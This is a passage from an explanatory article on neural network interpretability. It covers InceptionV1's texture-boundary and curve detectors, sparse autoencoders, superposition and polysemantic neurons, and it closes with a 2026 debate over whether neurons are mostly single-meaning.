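The photographs that most strongly activate these neurons often show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. To test the description, Schubert and colleagues made artificial images with high spatial frequency on one side and low spatial frequency on the other, and varied the angle of the boundary and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen neurons covered all angles.

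The incoming weights show how the network does this. The strongest ones come from two groups of third-layer neurons, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to smooth ones. All fifteen detectors use the same two groups, in different spatial arrangements. If H and L are the responses of the fine and smooth groups, a detector for fine texture on the left computes roughly

```
Y = max(0, H_left − L_left + L_right − H_right)
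```

Here are the outputs for made-up responses of 8 and 1:

| Patch | H and L on the left | H and L on the right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine left, smooth right | 8, 1 | 1, 8 | 14 |
| fine on both sides | 8, 1 | 8, 1 | 0 |
| smooth on both sides | 1, 8 | 1, 8 | 0 |
| smooth left, fine right | 1, 8 | 8, 1 | 0 |

Schubert and colleagues noticed that the weights within each column have a 1-2-1 pattern, like those of a Sobel edge filter. The detector is therefore a bit like a Sobel filter applied to texture instead of brightness.

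They identified the two groups more formally by factorising the weights, which means approximating them as a sum of two parts. Each part is a list of non-negative amounts, one per third-layer neuron, multiplied by a map of positive and negative weights over positions. This alone is weak evidence that the groups exist, because a factorisation into two parts always produces two parts. The better evidence is that one group responded to high frequencies in plain artificial textures and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of angle.

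A few details fit this account less neatly. Neuron 181 in the third layer already responds to a contrast between two textures, yet the detectors seem to use it as just another sign of fine texture. InceptionV1's connections into this layer also pass through a narrow intermediate step, which may make the two groups look cleaner, though Schubert and colleagues found similar groups in networks without that step. They did not report testing the account by removing the detectors or rebuilding them by hand, so it has passed only tests of description and prediction.

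### From texture changes to object boundaries

A change in texture often marks the boundary between two objects, but it can also occur within one object. High-low frequency detectors also respond, for example, where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen. The fifth layer combines these detectors with other cues. Its neuron 345, for instance, detects vertical boundaries, and its inputs include high-low frequency detectors and detectors for edges, colour contrasts and ends of lines.

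This neuron has positive weights from high-low detectors facing both ways, so it responds whether the fine texture is on the left or the right. Complex Gabor detectors similarly add the responses to two opposite cases. In some neurons, negative weights reduce the output where a texture change would interrupt a region that should be continuous.

Schubert and colleagues ranked the fifth-layer neurons by the strength of their connections to the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top 20 were boundary detectors of some kind.

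Unlike Canny's detector, a high-low frequency detector gives little or no output in the middle of a lawn, where the texture is equally fine on both sides, but it can respond where the lawn meets a smooth path. This at least partly explains how a learned network can distinguish texture from an object's outline, and people can read this explanation from the weights.

### What the survey left unsettled

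The first layer of InceptionV1 is messier than in other networks, and many of its filters are imperfect Gabor functions or colour contrasts. Olah's team guess that this is because the gradient reached the early layers poorly during training. The network predates common remedies such as batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output to a standard average and spread. The team show that a later version trained with batch normalisation has cleaner filters. This fits their explanation, but comparing two versions of one network can't rule out other causes.

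Many neurons fit no family, especially in the fifth layer, possibly because a single neuron is the wrong unit to label. Some seem to be an early stage in detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Neuron 44 in the second layer, left unclassified in the survey, contributes to several features, including brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabors.

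Labelled neurons can also be mixtures. The survey's boundary detectors include neuron 376 in the fifth layer, which responds more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur, both at the same angle. Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't estimate how common they are.

Olah's team suspected that some of their families were "real" and called others categories of convenience. They compared their work to Mendeleev's sorting of the chemical elements, which was useful before anyone had a theory to explain it. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) gives some support for the earliest families. It describes an automatic method that looks for the image properties that account for most of the variation in a group of neurons, and reports that the method correctly identified them in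 the first two layers of InceptionV1, where the families were least in doubt.

Voss and colleagues found stronger evidence for the division between coloured and colourless filters in InceptionV1, whose first two layers, unlike AlexNet's, are not split in two. When they factorised the weights between these layers, the largest factor separated colour from black and white, and the second appeared to be spatial frequency. They therefore expected that a first layer split into more than two branches would also divide by frequency. They trained a small network with four branches, which specialised in high-frequency black-and-white filters, medium-frequency filters that were mostly black and white, medium-frequency colour filters and low-frequency colour filters.

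Olah and colleagues also tested some families from the fifth layer. Many families consist of rotated copies of one feature, so the researchers trained a new network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design. It learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors, which they count as a successful prediction. But the network classified images very poorly, and the matching relied on people's judgement of what the neurons detect. The researchers also warn that members of a natural family may be wired slightly differently, so understanding one copy doesn't guarantee understanding the rest.

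### The same families in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They also found some candidates in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places instead of objects.

Entezari and Bair (2019) had already found much the same thing in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, while investigating why some neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, prefer blurred shapes. They showed similar shapes to AlexNet and then examined the photographs that most strongly activated each of its neurons. By their estimate, 36 of the 256 neurons in the second layer mainly detected boundaries between sharp and blurred regions, and another 16 did so secondarily.

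They made these judgements by eye, but their independence from Olah's team makes the agreement more convincing. Their results also show that a reasonable test can miss a feature. Only one of the seven second-layer neurons that met their strict criterion for preferring blurred shapes was a boundary detector of this type. Blurring a whole shape excites one half of a boundary detector's receptive field and inhibits the other, so the effects can cancel out.

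### A parallel in the visual cortex of mice

Entezari and Bair predicted that neurons of this kind could exist in the visual cortex. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar in mice. They recorded thousands of neurons while the mice viewed photographs, then trained a network to predict the neurons' responses. For each neuron, they used the network to create 20 images that should all excite it but were as different from each other as possible. They then showed these images to the same mice.

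Many neurons had receptive fields with two parts. One part responded to a texture even when it shifted, while the other required a fixed pattern. In about three quarters of the neurons, the shift-tolerant part preferred higher spatial frequencies. In live mice, images built from this two-part description produced 86% of the response to the original 20 images. Images built by treating the whole receptive field as one texture produced only 31%.

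Ding and colleagues say that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. The match isn't exact, because the smooth side of a mouse neuron's receptive field needs a particular pattern, whereas InceptionV1's detectors respond to smooth textures more generally. The evidence that the mouse neurons prefer object boundaries also comes from the predictive model, which Ding and colleagues tested on photographs of birds with the outlines marked. They have not yet looked for the same arrangement in monkeys, whose primary visual cortex differs from that of mice in important ways.

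## The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Most labels in the survey of InceptionV1 were first hypotheses. Olah's team examined one family much more closely: ten neurons in the fifth layer (layer 3b) that respond to curves. They expected this to take a week, but it took months. Nearly all researchers accept that first-layer filters detect something like edges, but many doubt that later neurons have clear meanings. The team chose curves partly because of this disagreement, since a curve is only a modest step beyond an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the pixels that researchers can trace every connection back to the image.

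Each of the ten neurons responds best to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels that bulge in a particular direction. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) does not count neurons that detect circles, spirals or sharp corners as curve detectors. A curve's orientation covers the full 360°, because an arch turned upside down bulges the opposite way, whereas a straight line looks the same after a 180° turn.

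The team made four claims about these neurons. The first, causality, is that curves themselves excite the neurons, rather than something that often accompanies curves. The second, generality, is that the neurons respond to curves of many radii, colours and textures. The third, purity, is that they have no important second function, and the fourth, family, is that together they cover every orientation.

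### Tests on photographs

Feature visualization gives good evidence that curves cause these neurons to fire. The optimiser adds only what raises a neuron's output, and the resulting images always contained curves, even when the team also optimised for variety. But this method shows only what excites a neuron most. A neuron could respond strongly to curves and weakly to many other things, so the team also studied the full range of responses of one neuron, number 379.

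Before the ReLU, this neuron's average value over ImageNet is about −200, and it fires in 11% of cases. Clear curves in the preferred orientation give the strongest responses, while curves that are too flat or slightly tilted give weak ones. Values near zero before the ReLU come mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative values come from curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation.

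Nick Cammarata, one of the team, then sorted more than 800 images by hand into four categories: curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing a different way. He did this without seeing how strongly each image had excited the neuron. The categories corresponded well to different levels of response, and the images that excited the neuron strongly were reliably curves.

Strong responses are very rare, though, so this might say little about what the neuron usually passes on to later layers. The team therefore weighted each level of response a by how often it occurs:

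```
average response = Σ(a)  a · p(a)
```

Suppose a neuron outputs 50 in 10% of cases, 500 in 1% and 0 otherwise. Only one eleventh of its nonzero responses are strong, but they contribute 0.01 × 500 = 5 to its average response, as much as the weak ones (0.1 × 50 = 5). Measured by contribution to the average, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of neuron 379's response.

The remaining 45% came from images in which Cammarata saw no suitable curve. Some of this is probably labelling error, because after hundreds of curves he began to see afterimages and couldn't always tell whether a faint curve was real. The team checked by tracing responses back one layer. Each fourth-layer neuron contributes its output times its weight to the response before the ReLU. Pictures of these contributions showed subtle curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images. However, people who expect curves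 may see them too readily in such pictures, so the evidence for purity is weaker than the evidence for causality.

### Drawn curves and angles

To test the claim about the family, the team rotated photographs that excite one curve detector. Its response was bell-shaped, peaking at the detector's preferred orientation. As that response fell, the response of the detector for the next orientation rose.

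Photographs aren't labelled with the radius and orientation of the curves in them, so the team also tested the neurons on drawn curves. Simple drawings raised the neurons' responses to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on ImageNet. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference, which is evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general. The neurons also tolerated a wide range of radii. They responded partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, which makes sense if a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius.

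This last result suggests that the neurons might instead respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. The team tested this with angles made of two straight lines. A neuron responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle was as close as possible to that curve. The team then rounded the corner in steps, and the strongest response rose at every step. The neurons therefore respond more strongly to a smooth curve than to an angle in the same position.

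### How the weights build a curve

The fifth-layer detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the fourth layer. Each pair of neurons has a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When both neurons prefer arches, the grid looks roughly like this:

```
0  0  0  0  0
0  1  1  1  0
1  0  0  0  1
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
```

The positive weights form an arch. At each point along it, the later neuron responds to a small piece of curve that runs in the right direction, which Olah and colleagues call a "tangent curve". If the early detector responds most to a slightly tilted arch, the weights are larger on the side of the arch that the detector matches better. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path.

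The simpler detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The team call these responses "echoes", and the negative weights can correct for them. Suppose one of these detectors outputs 4 for a curve of its own orientation, 2 for a straight edge and 1 for an opposite curve. The table shows the result if each stimulus covers all five positions and the later neuron has weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of −5.

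| Stimulus | Early detectors, same orientation | Early detectors, opposite orientation | Sum with bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matching curve | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 10 | 10 |
| straight edge | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 | −5 | 0 |
| opposite curve | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 | −20 | 0 |

This subtraction is a likely reason the real fifth-layer detectors have no echoes. These detectors' partial response to straight edges probably comes from the line detectors, which are not in the table.

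The same pattern of weights appears in all the curve detectors, rotated to match each one's orientation, so someone who understands one detector understands most of the wiring of the others.

This description simplifies the network in two ways. First, the connections pass through a narrow intermediate step, as in the layer below, and the team multiplied the weights into and out of that step to get a single 5×5 grid for each pair of neurons. This ignores the ReLU between the two sets of weights. Second, the description leaves out many smaller weights whose role the team doesn't know.

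The sixth layer uses the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces. It also contains neurons that look like curve detectors but probably detect something else. Neuron 406, for example, seems to detect an upward curve, with puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so "tilted circle" describes it better.

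### A hand-built copy

If this account of the weights is correct, a person should be able to use it to write working weights by hand. Olah did this with the Python program mentioned earlier, choosing the values without looking at the original weights. His network has around 50,000 parameters. It starts with Gabor filters and combines them into detectors for rough lines, then for lines and simple curves, and finally for full curves. At each stage, the positive weights lie along the shape that the next neuron should detect.

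Most of these numbers are rotated copies of others. By one estimate, symmetry reduces the amount a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, which would leave roughly a thousand numbers. That is far more than Canny's filter needs, but people can still use a description of that size.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested the artificial neurons on drawn curves and found that they approximate the natural neurons across a range of radii and orientations. But they lack the natural neurons' tolerance for different colours and textures. In InceptionV1, the shape detectors gradually incorporate texture and colour neurons from layer to layer, and some of the unexplained small weights may help handle colour and texture.

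The copies partly pass rebuilding, the strictest of the four tests. This shows that the described steps are enough to detect curves in simple drawings. A harder test would be to replace the original neurons inside InceptionV1 with the copies without lowering its accuracy, because later layers need detectors that work on photographs. The copies would probably do worse on photographs, where colour and texture vary much more.

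### Combing, fragile responses and gaps

The curve detectors also respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve, on either side of it. No one would have designed them to do this. The team call it "combing", because the lines look like the teeth of a comb. It also occurs in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. There may be a parallel in the brain. When researchers searched for images that excite a neuron in area V4 of a macaque, one of the most effective was a circle with lines sticking out of it.

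Curve detectors may respond to perpendicular lines, an effect called combing, because many curves in the modern world have them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing might also help the network use curve detectors to find fur. Or it could be a side effect of the wiring. A curve detector has to distinguish a single strong line from a repeating texture, so it weakly penalises parallel lines next to the curve, and rewarding perpendicular ones may be a simple way to do something similar. The team did not favour any of these explanations.

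Combing also matters in practice. The team built a prototype that traces the curves in a photograph by following what excites the curve detectors. It separated lines and curves clearly but also drew unwanted perpendicular lines along them. The team did not compare it with classical curve-tracing methods and thought the best of those would probably beat it.

A more serious problem for the account is that the responses are fragile. Barely visible changes to the orientation or radius of a drawn curve can change a neuron's response by several standard deviations. The Gabor detectors in the second layer behave similarly. The description "responds to curves of this orientation" predicts the general level of the response, but not these sudden changes. The team varied only two properties of a drawing, so they suspect that changing pixels freely could produce much worse failures.

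The family of ten neurons also leaves two large gaps and a few smaller ones in the orientations it covers. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two quite different directions, cover some of the missing orientations.

Studying neurons this closely takes a long time. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers, but few had been studied nearly as closely as the curve detectors. The team responded to the concern about time by saying that they had understood the basics of the curve family at first glance and spent the months on the details. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants a rough map of a network, but Olah needed the details to know which weights to write.

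### Sparse autoencoders

The double curve neurons suggest that single neurons may be the wrong units to study. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for better ones. It resembles Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, but it works on a layer's activity instead of photographs, and its encoder calculates the amount of each pattern in one step.

Let x be the list of all the neurons' outputs at one position in the image. The autoencoder calculates an amount fᵢ for each feature i in its dictionary, then adds up the features' directions dᵢ in those amounts to rebuild x:

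```
fᵢ = max( 0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ )

x̂  = b + Σ(i) fᵢ · dᵢ

L  = ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ · Σ(i) fᵢ · ‖dᵢ‖
```

Gradient descent sets the encoder weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants cᵢ and b to lower the average loss L. As in sparse coding, L is the rebuilding error plus a penalty, with weight λ, on using many features at once. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise making every direction 100 times longer and every amount 100 times smaller would remove most of the penalty without changing the result.

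Take two neurons and a dictionary of three features with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and let b be zero. If the neurons output (3, 4), there are at least two ways to rebuild this exactly:

```
3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1)  =  (3, 4)      penalty 7λ
5·(0.6, 0.8)         =  (3, 4)      penalty 5λ
```

The second has a lower loss, so training favours an encoder that uses the middle feature alone. For instance, the encoder could compute the first feature's amount as max(0, x₁ − 0.75·x₂), which is 3 when the neurons output (3, 0) but 0 when they output (3, 4). No single neuron corresponds to the middle feature. If that feature represented curves at an intermediate orientation, a researcher who studied the neurons one by one would miss it.

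This dictionary has more features than the layer has neurons. That is useful if networks use superposition, storing more features than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

### Curve detectors that the neurons do not show

Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder of this sort on the branch of layer 3b with 5×5 filters, which contains most of the curve detectors. The autoencoder had eight features for every neuron and a λ of 0.0000035. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet image, favoring positions where the neurons were active, because plain backgrounds produce little activity. The autoencoder processed five billion examples.

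Gorton then repeated the test with drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in several of the gaps. The network represents these missing curves with combinations of neurons.

One of the double curve neurons, number 359, split mainly into three features. Two responded to single curves, one for each of the neuron's preferred orientations, and the third was another double curve detector. To test whether the third feature was the autoencoder's mistake, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with higher values of λ. The double curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This is decent evidence that the neuron mixes two features, because a higher penalty by itself tends to weaken every feature. It also shows that the answer depends on λ, which the researcher chooses.

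Autoencoders trained on the whole layer later showed that features can be spread across branches, contrary to Gorton's assumption that the network would keep each feature within the branch whose filters suited it best. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The features from Gorton's original experiment on one branch are still valid, but an autoencoder trained this way misses features spread across several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studied connections between layers by removing one feature and finding what changed most in the next layer. It describes circuits that appear to link the 5×5 branches of successive layers.

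Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, also automated the search for rotated families. The method modifies a sparse autoencoder so that it is trained to predict, from the layer's activity for one image, the activity for 32 versions of that image (16 rotations in steps of 22.5°, and their mirror images). Each feature therefore has 32 directions, one per version, and comparing them reveals the feature's symmetry. The directions for 0° and 180° were nearly the same for a line detector, while those for curve detectors matched only after a full turn.

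The features also formed clusters that largely matched the families Olah's team had sorted by hand, and the clusters were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This makes it seem less likely that the curve family is only a convenient grouping, although the method was built to find families of rotated features and would be less likely to find other kinds.

### Curve detectors in other networks

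Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every sizeable vision model they examined carefully, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but called this evidence anecdotal. These models are all convolutional networks, so the similarity could also come from their shared architecture.

Vision transformers are a better test because they pass information between patches of the image using attention instead of sliding filters. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of several such networks. These autoencoders keep the k largest activations at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty term. In the second layer of one transformer, the method found features that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover all angles.

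The study also traced the inputs to one of the later features, which responds to the upper half of a curve. Colour contrasts in the first layer lead to a line detector in the next, then to a simple curve detector, and finally to the more complex one. The order is much the same as in InceptionV1, but the comparison is coarse because the study estimated the strength of each connection from gradients and averaged over all positions in the image. The resulting circuit shows which features contribute to a curve detector, but not whether it responds to them along an arc, which the 5×5 weights in InceptionV1 do show.

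### Many detectors or one continuous feature

The autoencoder's extra curve detectors make it hard to say how many curve detectors there are, because orientation is continuous and a bigger dictionary could always divide it more finely. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* argues more generally that no single autoencoder feature covers a whole curved structure, but a group of features can reconstruct it.

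In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that InceptionV1 has a single curve feature, and that the neurons and the autoencoder's features are fragments of it. They replace each direction in the dictionary with a block of several directions. For each input, the method keeps only the few most active blocks. The total activity in a block indicates how strongly a feature is present, and the position within the block indicates which version is present, such as a curve facing left or right.

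One block with 16 dimensions responded to curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turns through 360°, the block's activity m moves around a closed loop, which one can write as a sum of waves:

```
m(θ) = average + Σ(ω) [ pω · cos(ωθ) + qω · sin(ωθ) ]
```

Here θ is the curve's orientation, ω = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and pω and qω are fixed lists of 16 numbers. The first wave repeats after 360°, the second after 180° and the third after 120°. They account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% altogether. Random noise of the same total strength would put only about 0.06% in each of the higher waves, so the second and third waves are not just noise.

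They probably help separate neighbouring orientations. The table shows how similar the block's responses to two curves would be, after subtracting the average, if each wave traced a perfect circle.

| Difference in orientation | First wave only | First three waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 90° | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 180° | −1.00 | −0.60 |

With only the first wave, the next layer would receive similar inputs for curves 45° apart. Fel and colleagues also think curve neurons whose responses repeat after 180° respond to the second wave.

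These results don't really contradict the older account. A 16-dimensional block has room for the activity of all ten neurons, so it isn't surprising that one block can cover every orientation. Ten separate detectors with evenly spaced, bell-shaped responses would also trace a closed loop, with less variation in each successive wave. The way the neurons divide up the loop also matters, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and the next layer's weights apply to their individual outputs. The single feature is a shorter description of what the layer represents, but the ten neurons and their weights are still needed to explain how the network computes it. If orientation is one continuous feature, though, the number of curve detectors that a sparse autoencoder finds may depend more on its dictionary size than on anything in InceptionV1.

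## The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars

Curve detectors are unusually easy to interpret. Deeper in InceptionV1, some neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. The best known is neuron 55 of layer 4e, or 4e:55. (If layer 3b is the fifth layer, 4e is the tenth.) It appeared in a 2017 article on feature visualization, and Olah and colleagues used it in *Zoom In* as their example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. It responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs.

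They rejected the idea that the neuron detects a property shared by cats and cars. Feature visualization had produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which they took as evidence against "some subtle shared feature". In October 2026, Cammarata, a co-author, argued that there is a shared feature after all, a V shape.

### Why mixed neurons make circuits hard to read

A positive weight from a curve detector to a circle detector is easy to interpret, because curves are evidence of circles. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a neuron in the next layer is harder to interpret, because it could mean that cats excite that neuron, that cars do, or both. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine those separately.

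Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" such a network into one with pure features, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. They also proposed that these neurons arise because the network spreads each feature over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons. They called this superposition. The network may well be short of neurons, since layer 4e has 832, while the network has to distinguish 1,000 categories and needs many smaller features, such as fur and wheels, to do so.

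### Three features in two neurons

A team at Anthropic turned this idea into a toy model in 2022. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, analyse a version of it:

```
h  = W·x
x̂  = max(0, Wᵀ·h + b)
```

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present, each column of W is one feature's direction, and h lists the neurons' outputs. The second line estimates x from h.

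Suppose there are two neurons and three features, which we can call cat, car and flower. Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so the best arrangement spaces them 120° apart:

```
cat = (1, 0)     car = (−0.5, 0.87)     flower = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so measuring one feature also picks up some of the others. The table shows the results for b = 0.

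| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat, car, flower before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| flower | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. Two features together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is usually absent. If each feature independently appears in 1% of images, about 1% of the images with any feature contain more than one, but that share rises to four in seven if each feature appears in half of all images.

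(These neurons can output negative numbers, unlike InceptionV1's. A network could get around this by adding 1 to both outputs and subtracting it again in the next layer.)

Neuron 1's output is ambiguous on its own, since −0.5 could mean a car or a flower, and 0.5 could mean a faint cat or a clear cat with a car. The two neurons' outputs together identify any single feature. But the meaningful units are three directions, and neither neuron shows them by itself. This is why researchers search for directions with a sparse autoencoder instead of labelling neurons.

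Larger layers have much more room. With n features in d neurons, the largest overlap between two directions of length 1 is at least

```
√( (n − d) / (d·(n − 1)) )
```

This gives 0.5 for three features in two neurons, but only 0.095 for 1,000 features in 100 neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the toy model can identify every combination of up to roughly √d features, and nearly all random combinations of up to roughly d/log n, if the features are either on or off and their directions have suitably small overlaps.

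Two features can even share one neuron. If h = f₁ − f₂, then max(0, h) recovers f₁ and max(0, −h) recovers f₂, unless both features are present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this recovery becomes almost perfect as the features become rarer, while any linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained.

### Other ways to get a mixed neuron

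The toy model shows that superposition would produce polysemantic neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, because other things can produce them too.

One possible reason a neuron responds to unrelated features is that the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) for cat and (0.71, −0.71) for car. There are enough neurons for the features, and the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemantic neurons to this freedom of features to lie along directions that don't match single neurons. In its examples from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, one neuron responds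 to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. The paper accepts that nonlinearities push features towards single neurons, but not that they align them completely.

A network with more neurons than features might also mix features by accident. Random starting weights can favor the same neuron for two features, and if those features rarely appear together, there is little training pressure to separate them. Shi and colleagues' survey discusses this as "incidental polysemanticity". It need not be rare. If 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so we should expect about five shared neurons.

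Some of a neuron's apparent meanings may also come from how researchers look at it. Photographs fall into natural groups, so the ones that most strongly activate a randomly chosen direction could easily include a cluster of cats and a cluster of cars. Similarly, Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which sparse autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even when experimenters kept their directions close to the random starting values. Clear groups of images are therefore weak evidence that the network uses a direction for anything in particular.

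Finally, a neuron might detect one thing that people don't recognise. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. The examples that activate it would seem unrelated until the researcher learned the concept. Cammarata's explanation of 4e:55 also involves a missing concept, but an easy one.

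### Cammarata's essay

Cammarata, who now works at the American interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes it at length. Cammarata had seen the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing it might show. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

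HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also excite the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames. These extra cases are the strongest evidence, because someone who thought of 4e:55 as a cat and car detector would not have expected it to respond to a pool table. Cammarata also reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

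"V shape" is still a loose description. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* says that the neuron does not fire for a snail's shell, as one would expect, or for a Dobermann's face. A Dobermann's head is a long wedge, so a pointed shape can't be enough to make the neuron fire. The 2020 images also contained fur, whiskers and eyes, which must have raised the neuron's output but are absent from a bare V. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature underlying both. This account fits the older evidence better than a pure V detector would.

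The essay calls the general pattern "recursive generalization". A neuron first learns one thing and then extends to related things. In a language model, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Another neuron fired on "pr", on some Bengali text and on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" in both.

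Under superposition, unrelated features share neurons because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere. Recursive generalization instead puts features in the same neuron because they are similar in some way that is useful to the network. Cammarata helped propose both explanations and favoured superposition until recently. He now thinks that most apparent cases of superposition come from recursive generalization, poor tools, poor explanations, or networks that learned badly because of their architecture or training data.

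In the passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he also says that he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car", and now thinks of them as control flow. On this view, the useful question is "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". For 4e:55, that would be pointed things and round things.

### The audits of language models

One reinterpreted neuron is weak evidence about networks in general, so the audits matter more. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only 1.7% of them, or about 5,200, interpretable by its most generous measure. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference.

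The measures can explain much of it, though. In the 2023 prediction test, a language model wrote a short description of each neuron, and a model then had to predict the neuron's activity on new text from that description alone. A neuron with one main meaning can fail this test, for example if the description accounts for its strong responses but not its weak ones. Even the best-studied curve detector often responded to images with no obvious curve in them. Part of the improvement may also come from better explanations, because the models that now write them are far more capable than those of 2023. Nobody can separate the two using the published figures.

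Cammarata did a preliminary audit of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model. Neurons in this model can output both positive and negative numbers, and a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. A more detailed technical companion paper was planned but not yet out when the essay appeared.

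A high share of clean poles helps someone who wants to label a network's parts, but it doesn't rule out superposition. In the earlier neuron h = f₁ − f₂, f₁ stands for cats and f₂ for tax law. Each pole represents exactly one feature, so the audit would count both as clean. But the neuron still holds two unrelated features in one dimension, which is the simplest possible case of superposition.

### Objections and replies

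Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he complained that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

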